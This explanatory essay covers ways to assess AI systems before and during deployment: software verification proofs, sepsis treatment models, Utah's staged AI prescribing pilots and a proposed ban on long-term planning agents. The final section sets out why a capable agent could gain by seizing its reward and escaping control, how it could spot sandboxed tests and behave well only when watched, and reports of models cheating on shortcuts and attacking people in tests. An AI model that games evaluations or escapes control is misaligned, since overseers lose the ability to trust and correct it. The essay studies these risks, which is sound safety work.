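People can prove theorems about a program because precise rules determine what each of its instructions does. Until recently, such proofs were too expensive for most software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and a company called Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse.

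EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about existing "fuzz tests", small programs that feed a library large numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. The proofs show that each of the 239 compiled programs exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition that the programmer wrote into the code). They apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors, and running in a mathematical model of the processor and the Linux operating system. The programs must also be single-threaded, carrying out one sequence of instructions at a time.

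No amount of fuzz testing could establish this. There are about 10²⁴ possible inputs of just ten bytes, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 38 million years to try them all.

The guarantee does not cover an application that uses the library in ways the fuzz test did not, or a laptop with a different kind of processor. It also excludes applications that run several threads, which can fail when two threads change the same piece of memory at once. Because the guarantee mostly concerns crashes, an image library could satisfy it and still display photographs upside down.

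Attempting the proofs was useful even where a proof at first failed. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, describes about 180 million lines of proofs for Rocq, another proof assistant, and says Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

### A correct proof of the wrong property

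The specification is the exact statement that a proof establishes, and a program can satisfy it and still do the wrong thing. Suppose a hospital wants a program that sorts its waiting list by urgency, and a programmer writes this specification:

for all positions i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j]

Suppose a programmer specifies only that a sorting program's output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two entries in the wrong order. The programmer adds that the output must be as long as the input, but a program that returns the right number of zeros meets both requirements. So the programmer also requires the output to contain exactly the same entries as the input, each the same number of times. The specification is now correct, and an AI writes a program and proves that the program meets it.

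But the hospital scores urgency from 1 to 5, with 5 the most urgent, so the program puts the patients who can't wait at the bottom of the list. Every step of the proof is valid, and a better kernel would not find the mistake, because nothing in the mathematics specifies which end of the scale is urgent. A nurse who looked at one sorted list would see the mistake immediately.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing what to prove and how to model the program. They work for a firm that sells verification, but figures from a Google project support their argument. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, and other agents then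 searched for proofs on their own. The resulting proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, which people have to trust. Those 26,000 lines are about 1/250 the length of the proofs, but reviewing them would still mean reading more than 500 pages at 50 lines per page.

A proof's validity is also not evidence that publishing it is safe. One bug that OpenNET describes, in the widely used library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them. A correct demonstration of such a bug helps attackers until users install the fix. The same would be true of a proof that some common form of encryption is easy to break. Publishing is therefore a separate task with its own harm to rule out, and nobody can test it safely, because it can't be undone once people have read the proof.

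### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof from software to AI systems that act in the physical world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

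Take the city that wants an AI to time its traffic lights. The world model would describe how fast cars approach the junction, how quickly they brake and how often drivers ignore a red light. The specification might limit the risk of additional collisions, and the verifier would have to show that

P(additional collision in a year | controller, world model) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest risk that the city will accept. If the proof went through and the model was right, the city would have its answer before the AI had controlled a single light. For the gate this is very attractive, since it would replace a dangerous experiment with a calculation.

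One objection is that nobody can prove that the world model is accurate. A kernel can confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions about drivers, but not that real drivers behave that way. If the model leaves out black ice, the proof remains valid, but cars can still crash on it. Reactor engineers have the same problem when they overlook a kind of demand in their tests.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can be incomplete or inexact. It can account for uncertainty, for instance by allowing a range of braking distances, so that the guarantee holds across that range. People can inspect the model and test its predictions as they would test any scientific theory. The system can also compare the model with what happens and switch to a simple safe mode when the two differ.

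This works well for the junction, because the city can test the model against years of recorded traffic and the lights can switch to flashing amber when something unexpected happens. The reply is weaker where an unexpected event does its damage before a monitor can react, or where no safe mode exists. Allowing for more uncertainty also has a drawback, because a model that allows for every possibility may leave the AI unable to do anything useful. For example, a controller could easily meet a limit on collisions by keeping every light red, but then no traffic would move. Where the harm is rare and irreversible, it may also be impossible to safely collect the data needed to test the model.

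Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency started a programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024 to develop the approach. The large proofs of 2026 are about the inside of a computer, a far more predictable world. The work on Signal and the 123 libraries already has all three parts of the design, and its world model is a model of the processor. Manufacturers publish what each instruction is supposed to do and build their chips to match, whereas researchers have to estimate a model of drivers or patients from data.

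## Medical treatment: estimates from patient records and release in stages

Hospital staff record what treatment each patient received and what happened next. A developer can use these records to estimate how patients would fare if an AI system chose their treatment, before it has treated anyone. This method puts nobody at risk, but the records reflect doctors' decisions rather than the AI's. The system can also treat real patients while doctors check its decisions, with the checks relaxed if the results are good. Supervised treatment gives more direct evidence, although a rare harm may not appear until after the doctors have stopped checking every case.

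### Estimating a policy from old records

A treatment policy is a rule for choosing a treatment based on a patient's condition. Off-policy evaluation estimates the results of one policy from records of patients whom doctors treated under another. Its basic method, importance sampling, gives the most weight to records in which doctors did what the new policy would have done.

Suppose a hospital has n records, each covering T decisions. At step t the patient was in condition s_t and the doctors chose treatment a_t. Write D(a | s) for the probability that doctors choose treatment a in condition s, and A(a | s) for the probability that the AI does. The weight of the record is

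w = [A(a₁ | s₁) / D(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [A(a_T | s_T) / D(a_T | s_T)]

Let R be 1 if the patient survived and 0 if the patient died. The estimated survival rate under the AI is then the average of w × R over all n records:

V = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ) / n

where the subscripts now number the records.

Suppose the AI always makes one definite choice at each of five steps, and doctors make the same choice half the time. A record matches the AI at every step with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. Each matching record gets a weight of 32, and the others get a weight of zero. If a hospital has 3,200 records, the estimate therefore depends on the outcomes of roughly 100 of them. If 80 of those patients survived, the estimated survival rate under the AI is 80%, with a margin of error of at least about 8 percentage points either way. That margin is too wide to detect an AI that saved three more patients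 in every hundred than the doctors did. With ten steps, only about three of the 3,200 records would match.

If the AI recommends something that doctors never do, no patient record matches the recommendation. The method therefore works best for policies that resemble current practice and is least useful for new treatments, where an AI could do the most good or the most harm.

A large database can make up for a shortage of matching records, but it can't fix hidden confounding. This happens when doctors base a decision on something that also affects the outcome and that nobody wrote down. Suppose half of a group of patients are much sicker than the other half, in a way that doctors can see at the bedside but that doesn't appear in the records. Doctors give a certain drug to 90% of the sicker patients and 10% of the others. The drug does nothing, and 40% of the sicker patients die, compared with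 5% of the others. Among patients who didn't get the drug, the death rate is

0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%

while the death rate in the whole group is 22.5%. Importance sampling would therefore credit an AI that never gave this useless drug with preventing more than half of all deaths.

Choosing treatments at random with known probabilities removes the problem, because the choice then can't depend on how ill a patient looks. Doctors can ethically do this when they consider two treatments about equally good, but not with a dose they believe is dangerous, so randomization gives no safe way to learn about such a dose.

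### The AI Clinician

The best-known example is the "AI Clinician", which Komorowski and colleagues introduced in the 2018 paper *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can cause dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors treat this with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give.

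Komorowski and colleagues sorted patients' conditions from about 17,000 intensive care admissions into 750 groups, and treatments into 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. From these records, the system learned which combination to recommend in each four-hour period to give a patient the best chance of surviving 90 days. The researchers then tested the policy on about 79,000 admissions at other hospitals. They used a form of importance sampling that divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of admissions, which makes the estimate steadier but slightly biased. Estimated outcomes were better under the AI's policy than under the doctors' decisions, and patients whose actual doses were close to the AI's recommendations died least often.

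Three days of treatment contain 18 four-hour periods. If doctors had a three-in-four chance of agreeing with the AI in each period, only about 1 record in 177 would have matched throughout. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) raised this problem in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, which uses sepsis as its main example. They also warned about hidden confounding, which a test at other hospitals doesn't remove, because doctors everywhere tend to treat sicker patients more aggressively. Confounding could also explain the low death rate among patients whose doses matched the AI's, since those patients may have been easier to treat. Komorowski later helped write guidelines advising readers of such studies to ask whether the system had all the information the doctors used, and how many patients the estimate actually rests on.

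The results also depend on how researchers set up the problem. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020), Lu, Shahn and colleagues trained a related system on sepsis records and varied the inputs, the length of each period, the definition of success and the random starting point. The recommended treatments changed with these choices, and a hospital can't tell from the records alone which version to trust.

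On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Large trials have since tested this general approach, though not the system itself. In the CLASSIC trial, published in 2022, 1,554 patients with septic shock received either restricted or standard amounts of fluid, and after 90 days 42.3% and 42.1% had died, respectively. The CLOVERS trial, published in 2023, compared a restrictive strategy that turned to vasopressors earlier with a more generous use of fluid in 1,563 patients. By day 90, 14.0% and 14.9% had died before going home, a difference that chance could easily explain. Neither trial showed the large benefit estimated from patient records, though the AI Clinician could still be right about which patients need less fluid, because average results can hide differences between patients.

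Old records are more reliable for finding obvious mistakes. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four kinds of hazardous decision in sepsis treatment and counted how often the AI Clinician and the doctors made each one. The AI made fewer in three of the four categories, and retraining reduced its hazardous decisions further. This check doesn't require estimating who would have lived, so confounding matters much less. But it can only find hazards that somebody has thought of. Doing well on it would be a good reason to begin a supervised trial, but a weak one for letting the system treat patients alone.

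### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah began a supervised release of a different kind of medical AI. State law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend certain rules for companies that want to try out AI. Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, was the first medical company to use this arrangement for prescribing.

In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), patients who want a prescription renewed prove their identity and photograph the old label or pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against a pharmacy database and asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illnesses. It then either sends a renewal to the pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. It may renew a prescription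 for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

Doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards. From then on they review 5–10% of renewals each month. In a staged release like this, each increase in autonomy is supposed to depend on the results so far. The agreement lists what the company must measure at each stage, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no score that the system has to reach. The state could therefore wait until it has seen the results to decide what counts as good enough, and accept whatever the system achieved.

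The first results came out in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew and wanted more information on the remaining 9%. They considered 31% of its referrals overly cautious. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, a second doctor reviewed the disputed renewals, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two doctors approved.

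If the same rates held for 10,000 requests, the AI would recommend 7,200 renewals, including about 216 that neither doctor would approve. With a 10% sample in the final stage, nobody would review about 194 of those 216. Most would probably do no harm. For example, a doctor might want a blood test before renewing a drug, and the result might be normal. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported that nobody had told the Office of a serious safety incident. The company's analysis rated the risk from the disagreements it reported as minor to moderate at most.

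Agreement with a doctor is an imperfect proxy for patient safety here, because the doctors judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked a patient about bleeding, the doctor might approve a blood thinner without knowing the patient had begun to bleed. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small but doesn't give the number of cases, so its readers can't work out how rare a harm the sample could have revealed.

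Doctronic also cites a figure of 99.2%, which Fortune (2026) describes as how often the system matches doctors' decisions. The figure is from a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations and is the share in which the AI's treatment plan agreed with the doctor's. Its main diagnosis agreed in 81%. The consultations were about new complaints, which is a different task from renewing a drug that someone has taken for years. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, objects that even a small error rate can do real harm at scale. A 0.8% rate of disagreement would mean 800 cases in 100,000 decisions.

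### Objections from doctors and the state's replies

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that they had heard about the agreement only after the system was live, and argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement, because a patient may have developed side effects or no longer need the drug. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Smith often finds after six months that a patient's situation has changed.

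The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a doctor was approving every renewal, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the Office could change or cancel the pilot. This is a good answer for the first stage, since a doctor could stop a bad renewal before the patient took anything, but it doesn't address the board's worry about the later stages, when no doctor would check renewals beforehand.

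The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June, mainly about those stages. It argued that agreement with doctors doesn't by itself show that the system is safe to use alone, and asked for independent evidence on whether the system misses important problems or wrongly approves or denies renewals. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. If Doctronic's doctors saw that the AI had recommended a renewal, some of their agreement may be due to this bias.

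The company could address part of this cheaply and safely by mixing in requests from simulated patients whom the system should refuse, such as someone on a blood thinner who mentions black stools, a sign of internal bleeding. It could then count how often the AI and the reviewing doctor catch the problem. Such tests can include hundreds of examples of a danger that might appear once in thousands of real requests. As with simulated demands on a reactor, the tests are useful only if the simulated requests resemble real ones.

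In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, the physician Eric Bressman (2026) criticises the broader approach of letting companies choose their own benchmarks, deploy first and promise to study performance later. He proposes licensing medical AI as states license doctors, with common standards of competence before practice and continued supervision afterwards. A licence would give Utah the threshold its agreement lacks. But Bressman also considers board-style exams no longer meaningful for these systems, so somebody would first have to develop better tests.

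The state's most detailed reply concerns missing medical records. Doctronic can see which drugs a pharmacy has dispensed, but it doesn't reliably have laboratory results or notes from recent visits. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that emergency doctors, telehealth services and pharmacists often work without full records too. Utah already lets pharmacists supply some emergency refills without the prescriber's approval. The memorandum also cites estimates that about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and that 125,000 American deaths a year are linked to not taking medicines as prescribed. It therefore recommends encouraging patients to share their records or see a doctor online, but not requiring either.

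The comparison with current practice is fair, because the gate should count only the harm that the AI adds. But the Office concedes that its examples are not equivalent. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and missing information matters most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's renewals are meant to treat. At three months the Office also had no robust evidence of benefit, since most of the relevant measurements were to come later in the pilot. The number of deaths linked to missed medicines shows how large the problem is, but the pilot can help only patients who miss medicines because they have difficulty getting a renewal.

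### New prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah went further and allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to issue new prescriptions, but only from a short list of topical acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

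Under the 3/n rule from reactor testing, if doctors find no serious error among the first 100 patients, the state can be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is no higher than about 3%. After 500 patients without one, the limit falls to about 0.6%. The table compares these limits with Doctronic's stages and adds the chance that the reviewers would see no example of a harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000.

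| Patients reviewed | Point in the pilot | Highest rate consistent with no serious error (95% confidence) | Chance of seeing no case of a 1-in-1,000 harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | End of Nolla's first stage | 3% | 90% |
| 250 | End of Doctronic's first stage | 1.2% | 78% |
| 500 | End of Nolla's second stage | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,250 | End of Doctronic's second stage | 0.24% | 29% |

A harm that affects 1 in 10,000 patients would have about a 95% chance of not occurring in any of Nolla's first 500. Severe allergic reactions to acne creams are rare enough to be missed this way, as are unusual mistakes in diagnosis, such as treating a skin cancer as a stubborn spot. Fierce Healthcare's account of the Doctronic pilot describes a second stage in which the company checks only 10% of cases. If that stage still covered 1,000 patients, doctors would review about 100 of them instead of all 1,000.

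Even these figures hold only if a reviewer recognises every serious error. A doctor who reads a prescription the next day can notice the wrong drug, but not a reaction that begins three weeks later. The liver damage from fialuridine appeared in the thirteenth week. Reviewers can find delayed harm only if somebody contacts patients again. The first 500 patients may also differ from later ones, perhaps because they are more comfortable with a chatbot and describe their symptoms more clearly.

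The weekly sample can catch a system that has become clearly worse, provided that the errors made before then do no lasting damage. Suppose the system treats 1,000 patients a week, a doctor checks 100 of them, and an update makes the AI start getting 1 prescription in 100 wrong. The doctor has a 63% chance of seeing at least one error in the first week and a 95% chance within three weeks.

### Why the drug list matters as much as accuracy

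Nolla's pilot is easier to defend than these statistics suggest, because most of its possible mistakes are mild. If a cream irritates the skin, the patient can usually stop using it and recover. If an acne system and a blood-thinner system each made a bad decision once in 200 patients, the acne system would give a few people sore skin, while the blood-thinner system could cause a fatal bleed. A state might therefore accept an error rate of 1 in 200 for the cream but no more than 1 in 10,000 for the blood thinner. About 600 patients without a bad decision would support a claim that the acne system meets its limit, but the same claim for the blood-thinner system would take about 30,000.

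Review after the fact is also a safe check when the harm is reversible. During Nolla's second stage, the doctor can cancel a poor prescription after a day or two, usually before it does much harm. This is less true of a blood thinner. Refusing to renew one isn't automatically safe either, since a patient who runs out may have a stroke. A system that passes such cases to a doctor is therefore safe only if the doctor responds quickly.

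A short list also makes the evidence stronger. If Doctronic's first 250 patients each renewed one drug and spread their requests evenly over the list, doctors would see only one or two cases per drug. After 1,250 patients, they would still see only six or seven. Even if none of those renewals contained an error, the true error rate for that drug could still be about one in three. Experience with one blood-pressure drug helps in judging another, but much less in judging a blood thinner. If Nolla's list had five treatments, 500 patients would provide about 100 cases of each.

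The Office treats Doctronic's drug list as one of its main safeguards. The list excludes controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. The Office says it also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory tests, but some of those were still on it. In May the Office proposed removing flecainide, a treatment for irregular heartbeat that can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms. It also wanted recent laboratory results on file for the diuretic chlorthalidone and three drugs that prevent clots (clopidogrel and two blood thinners). For those three, it wanted Doctronic to ask about bleeding before each renewal and pass any patient who reported it to a doctor. By July, several drugs were off the list, including one for irregular heartbeat, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

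These changes support releasing the system in stages. The board's members and other experts could see the list, object to particular drugs and get some removed while doctors were still approving every renewal. But the people who objected already knew the drugs and didn't need the pilot's data to learn that flecainide is risky, so the state could have asked the board before the launch.

### How one approval led to another

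The law professor Michelle Mello supported giving the pilot serious consideration. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she acknowledges that many patients struggle to see a doctor and that many long-term prescriptions change little. She also warned that approving one use of AI tends to lead quickly to a much larger use than anyone first intended. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that Utah had by then cleared a second company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric drugs. Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah* reproduces a passage from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which Gerke and colleagues predict that the renewals could lead to AI writing first prescriptions on its own.

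In April, Utah officials had reassured the medical board that Doctronic's system was prohibited from starting new prescriptions. Less than six months later, the state approved Nolla's pilot, which does start them. Doctronic was still in its first stage after seven months, so when the state agreed to let another company work towards new prescriptions, it had not yet seen how AI renewals went without a doctor's prior approval. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, counts four pilots by October, with August AI's as the fourth.

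Utah can reply that it didn't rely on Doctronic's results to trust Nolla's system. Nolla has its own agreement, starts again with a doctor approving everything, and prescribes drugs that are on the whole much less dangerous than a blood thinner. The state also learned from the first pilot. Doctronic's terms of service had said the company could not be held liable for malpractice, and in May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asked the company to remove that clause. The Office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla, forbids such disclaimers from the start.

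Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes, once its system has proved safe. A good record with tablets would be weak evidence that the system is safe for injections, which the company left out for safety reasons. The state could require each new class of drug to start at the first stage, much as Soei's coding agents must qualify for autonomy separately in each class of task.

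## Long-term planning agents: the proposal to ban what cannot be safely tested

Utah's staged release assumes that an AI system will treat patients much the same once doctors stop checking every case. That is reasonable for a system that renews prescriptions, because it gains nothing by waiting for the checks to stop. An agent that plans years ahead might have a reason to behave well only while people are checking. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in April 2024, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that tests are unlikely to reveal this danger in a sufficiently capable agent, and that governments should therefore forbid developers to build one. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, are among the article's five co-authors.

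### Why escaping control could pay

A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long period. The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which developers give the agent a numerical reward for its results and it learns to act in ways that increase the reward.

Suppose a company has such an agent manage an investment fund for ten years. At the end of each year it receives a reward between 0 and 100, based on the fund's recorded value, and honest trading earns it about 60. It could also seize the computer that records the value, along with whatever people might use to take the computer back. Say this takes the whole first year, when the agent earns nothing, and then brings in 100 a year for the other nine. If the attempt fails, the company shuts the agent down and it earns nothing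 at all. With s for the chance of success, escape has the higher expected reward when

9 × 100 × s > 10 × 60

which means when s is above two thirds. An agent that counted only the current year's reward would never try, because the year would end before the effort paid off. A weak agent wouldn't try either, because it would be likely to fail. The danger requires both a long horizon and a great deal of ability, and the proposal covers only agents that have both.

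Michael Cohen gives a fuller version of the argument in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, based on an earlier paper with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. It assumes that the agent can think up explanations of what it observes at least as well as people can, and that it gathers information whenever the benefit outweighs the downside. It also assumes that the agent doesn't rule out in advance that it could get a high reward by interfering with how the reward reaches it, and that experimenting with this doesn't have an extremely large downside. Under these assumptions, if there is a way to take over successfully, a sufficiently advanced agent would probably do so. After that, it could still increase its expected reward by reducing the risk that something interferes with the reward. Because that risk never quite reaches zero, the agent would keep using more energy and resources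 to reduce it, and Cohen thinks human extinction would be a likely side effect.

The most doubtful assumption is that the agent would pursue the reward itself. Many people would refuse to enter a machine that fed them pleasant experiences, and an agent trained to manage a fund might likewise pursue good investments instead of a high reward. Cohen grants that people often don't behave like reward maximisers and that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. He expects very capable agents to be different, because an agent that is open-minded about where reward comes from will usually get more of it. His forecast is plausible, but it was about a kind of agent that didn't yet exist. He described the chatbots of 2024 as mainly imitators of human text, with some rather weak reinforcement learning on top.

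The case for the ban doesn't assume that every long-term planning agent would be dangerous. Cohen thinks some possible ones would be harmless and even magnificent. But nobody knows how to build those reliably, so a developer would have to test an agent to find out which kind it had built.

### Dangerous tests and uninformative ones

The most direct test would give the agent a real chance to escape. If there is a 10% probability that the agent would try, and an attempt would succeed, the test has a 10% probability of causing the disaster it was meant to rule out. Doctors stopped the first trial of the drug TGN1412 after it injured six men, but an escaped agent would try to prevent anyone from stopping it.

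The developer could instead fake the opportunity, for example by putting the agent in a sandbox where its actions don't have the effects it expects. If the agent is fooled and tries to escape, the developer sees this and shuts it down. If it detects the test, it has good reason to behave, because it must pass to reach the real world. Cohen expects such tricks to work for a while. Researchers might publish hundreds of papers over several years showing that a trick works on the best agents at the time, and none of those papers would apply to the first agent that detected it.

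A third possibility is a real opportunity with low stakes, such as access to an account containing $1,000. This would be safe, but a patient agent might leave the money alone. If stealing it meant losing a one-in-ten chance of controlling $1 million later, the agent would be giving up an expected $100,000 for $1,000. Releasing the agent in stages has the same weakness, since each stage gives it a reason to wait for the next.

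Bayes' rule gives the value of a pass. Let m be the probability, before the test, that the agent is misaligned, and let q be the probability that a misaligned agent passes. If well-behaved agents always pass, then

P(misaligned | pass) = mq / (mq + 1 − m)

If 100 of 1,000 agents are misaligned, m is 10%. If misaligned agents pass the test 10% of the time, 10 of them pass along with the 900 aligned agents, and the probability that an agent that passed is misaligned falls to 10/910, or about 1%. If misaligned agents pass 95% of the time, 95 of them pass, and the probability falls only to 95/995, or about 9.5%, so the developer learns almost nothing from the test.

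An agent that recognises one test will probably recognise the next by the same signs, so passing more tests would add little to the first result. Repetition would help if the results were independent, though an agent would have to pass 47 of the weaker tests to bring the probability below 1%.

The value of q can also change quickly from one model to the next. Suppose a misaligned agent always passes if it recognises the test, and passes 5% of the time if it doesn't. If it recognises 5% of tests, q is about 10% and a pass is strong evidence that an agent is aligned. If it recognises 95% of them, q is about 95% and a pass on the same test is nearly worthless as evidence.

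### How often models recognise a test

AI models now often suspect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In one test, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months. According to *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (Gonzales, 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the ability grows with each generation of its models and that this makes it harder to measure how often they break rules outside the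 laboratory.

The 96% is not an estimate of q, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and decide that it isn't. If it considers this just as often during real work, doing so doesn't help it tell tests from real work, and a misaligned model would have to behave well in both or risk getting caught. A well-behaved model may also notice a test, so the figure isn't evidence that Mythos 5.2 is misaligned. But it does mean that evaluators can't assume the model believed their scenario was real, so they have no grounds for assuming that q is low.

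To estimate q, evaluators would need to know how much awareness changes what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, whereas a model that was hiding something would be expected to do better in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions.

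*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting dishonest shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Four days earlier, peralice had written about models' lack of situational awareness. peralice calls the new result, which came from a couple of days' work on a single task, very tentative, but it resembles the sudden change that Cohen predicted.

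The two results are easier to reconcile if models respond mostly to what they think the tester wants. The line that peralice added mentions behaviour, so it also hints at what the benchmark is for. Without the hint, Fable 5.2 cheats nearly five times as often as the 7% figure suggests. Neither experiment provides much evidence about a model that is concealing a plan to escape, since few ordinary tasks offer a chance to take over anything.

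cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes awareness from "evaluation invariance", which means behaving the same way whether or not one believes there is a test. A model with perfect invariance could recognise every test and its results would still be reliable. Anthropic used tools that examine the model's internal workings to review its audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't report whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much. That is the information an outsider would need to correct the test results.

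Failures are still informative, even if the model suspects a test. After Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during one of AISI's security tests, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommended treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they found that the model's reasons for thinking its targets were simulated were often invalid. A failure can also be much stronger evidence than a pass. If well-behaved agents fail 1% of tests and misaligned ones fail 5%, a single failure raises the probability of misalignment from 10% to about 36%, whereas a pass lowers it only to about 9.6%.

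### What the ban would cover

Cohen and colleagues would forbid developers to build long-term planning agents above a certain level of capability, and would strictly control the resources needed to build them. The abstract of their article also mentions mandatory reporting. The ban applies to building rather than release because an agent might escape while developers are training or testing it. Cohen would relax the ban once somebody can verify that such an agent would turn down a chance to escape.

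The ban is much blunter than a gate on tasks. A banned agent couldn't do even harmless work, such as timing traffic lights, because the danger would come from the agent rather than the task. Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, however good they become, because he expects them to act much as those people would. He has also designed an agent that plans only to the end of one conversation with a person in a sealed room. To leave, the person presses a button that ends the conversation before the door opens. Nothing that happens outside can affect the agent's reward, so it has no incentive to influence the outside world. Cohen thinks people could build this, although a business would find it inconvenient, since the agent could deal with the economy only through someone walking in and out of the room.

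For everything else, a regulator would need to define "sufficiently capable". Cohen suggests listing the abilities an agent would need to escape, then estimating the resources and training needed to produce them. One measure is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Systems below some threshold would be exempt, but he is unsure whether it should be 10 to the power of twenty-something or thirty-something. Those thresholds differ by a factor of at least ten, and possibly far more than a billion, and the wrong choice would either ban harmless systems or miss dangerous ones.

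*Position* (2025), a paper on how to regulate AI agents, argues that limits on training computation miss agents that get their ability from computation they do while working. It proposes regulating agents by how far they can act on their own. This would cover a modest model that reasons for a long time about each step, but it could also cover a simple traffic-light controller, which may run for years without human help yet be unable to escape from anything.

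Cohen admits that the ban would stop some safe agents and doubts that anyone can separate safe agents from dangerous ones very precisely. He thinks better research would reduce the number of mistakes but that it's too risky for governments to wait for it. The strength of this argument depends largely on how much the safe agents would have achieved. If the ban stopped an agent from finding a cure for a common cancer, it would harm people too, even if nobody could identify them.

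### Testing the tools instead of the agent

Developers can gather some evidence about an agent's safety without fooling it. A "testbed" evaluation measures how well their methods work on a similar problem whose answer they know, much as aircraft engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel before anyone flies it. For instance, one team can train a model to misbehave whenever it sees a secret phrase, and ask a second team to find the flaw without knowing the phrase. In another testbed, developers train an AI on first-level physics problems and test it on second-level ones to learn how it might do on third-level problems, which nobody can mark.

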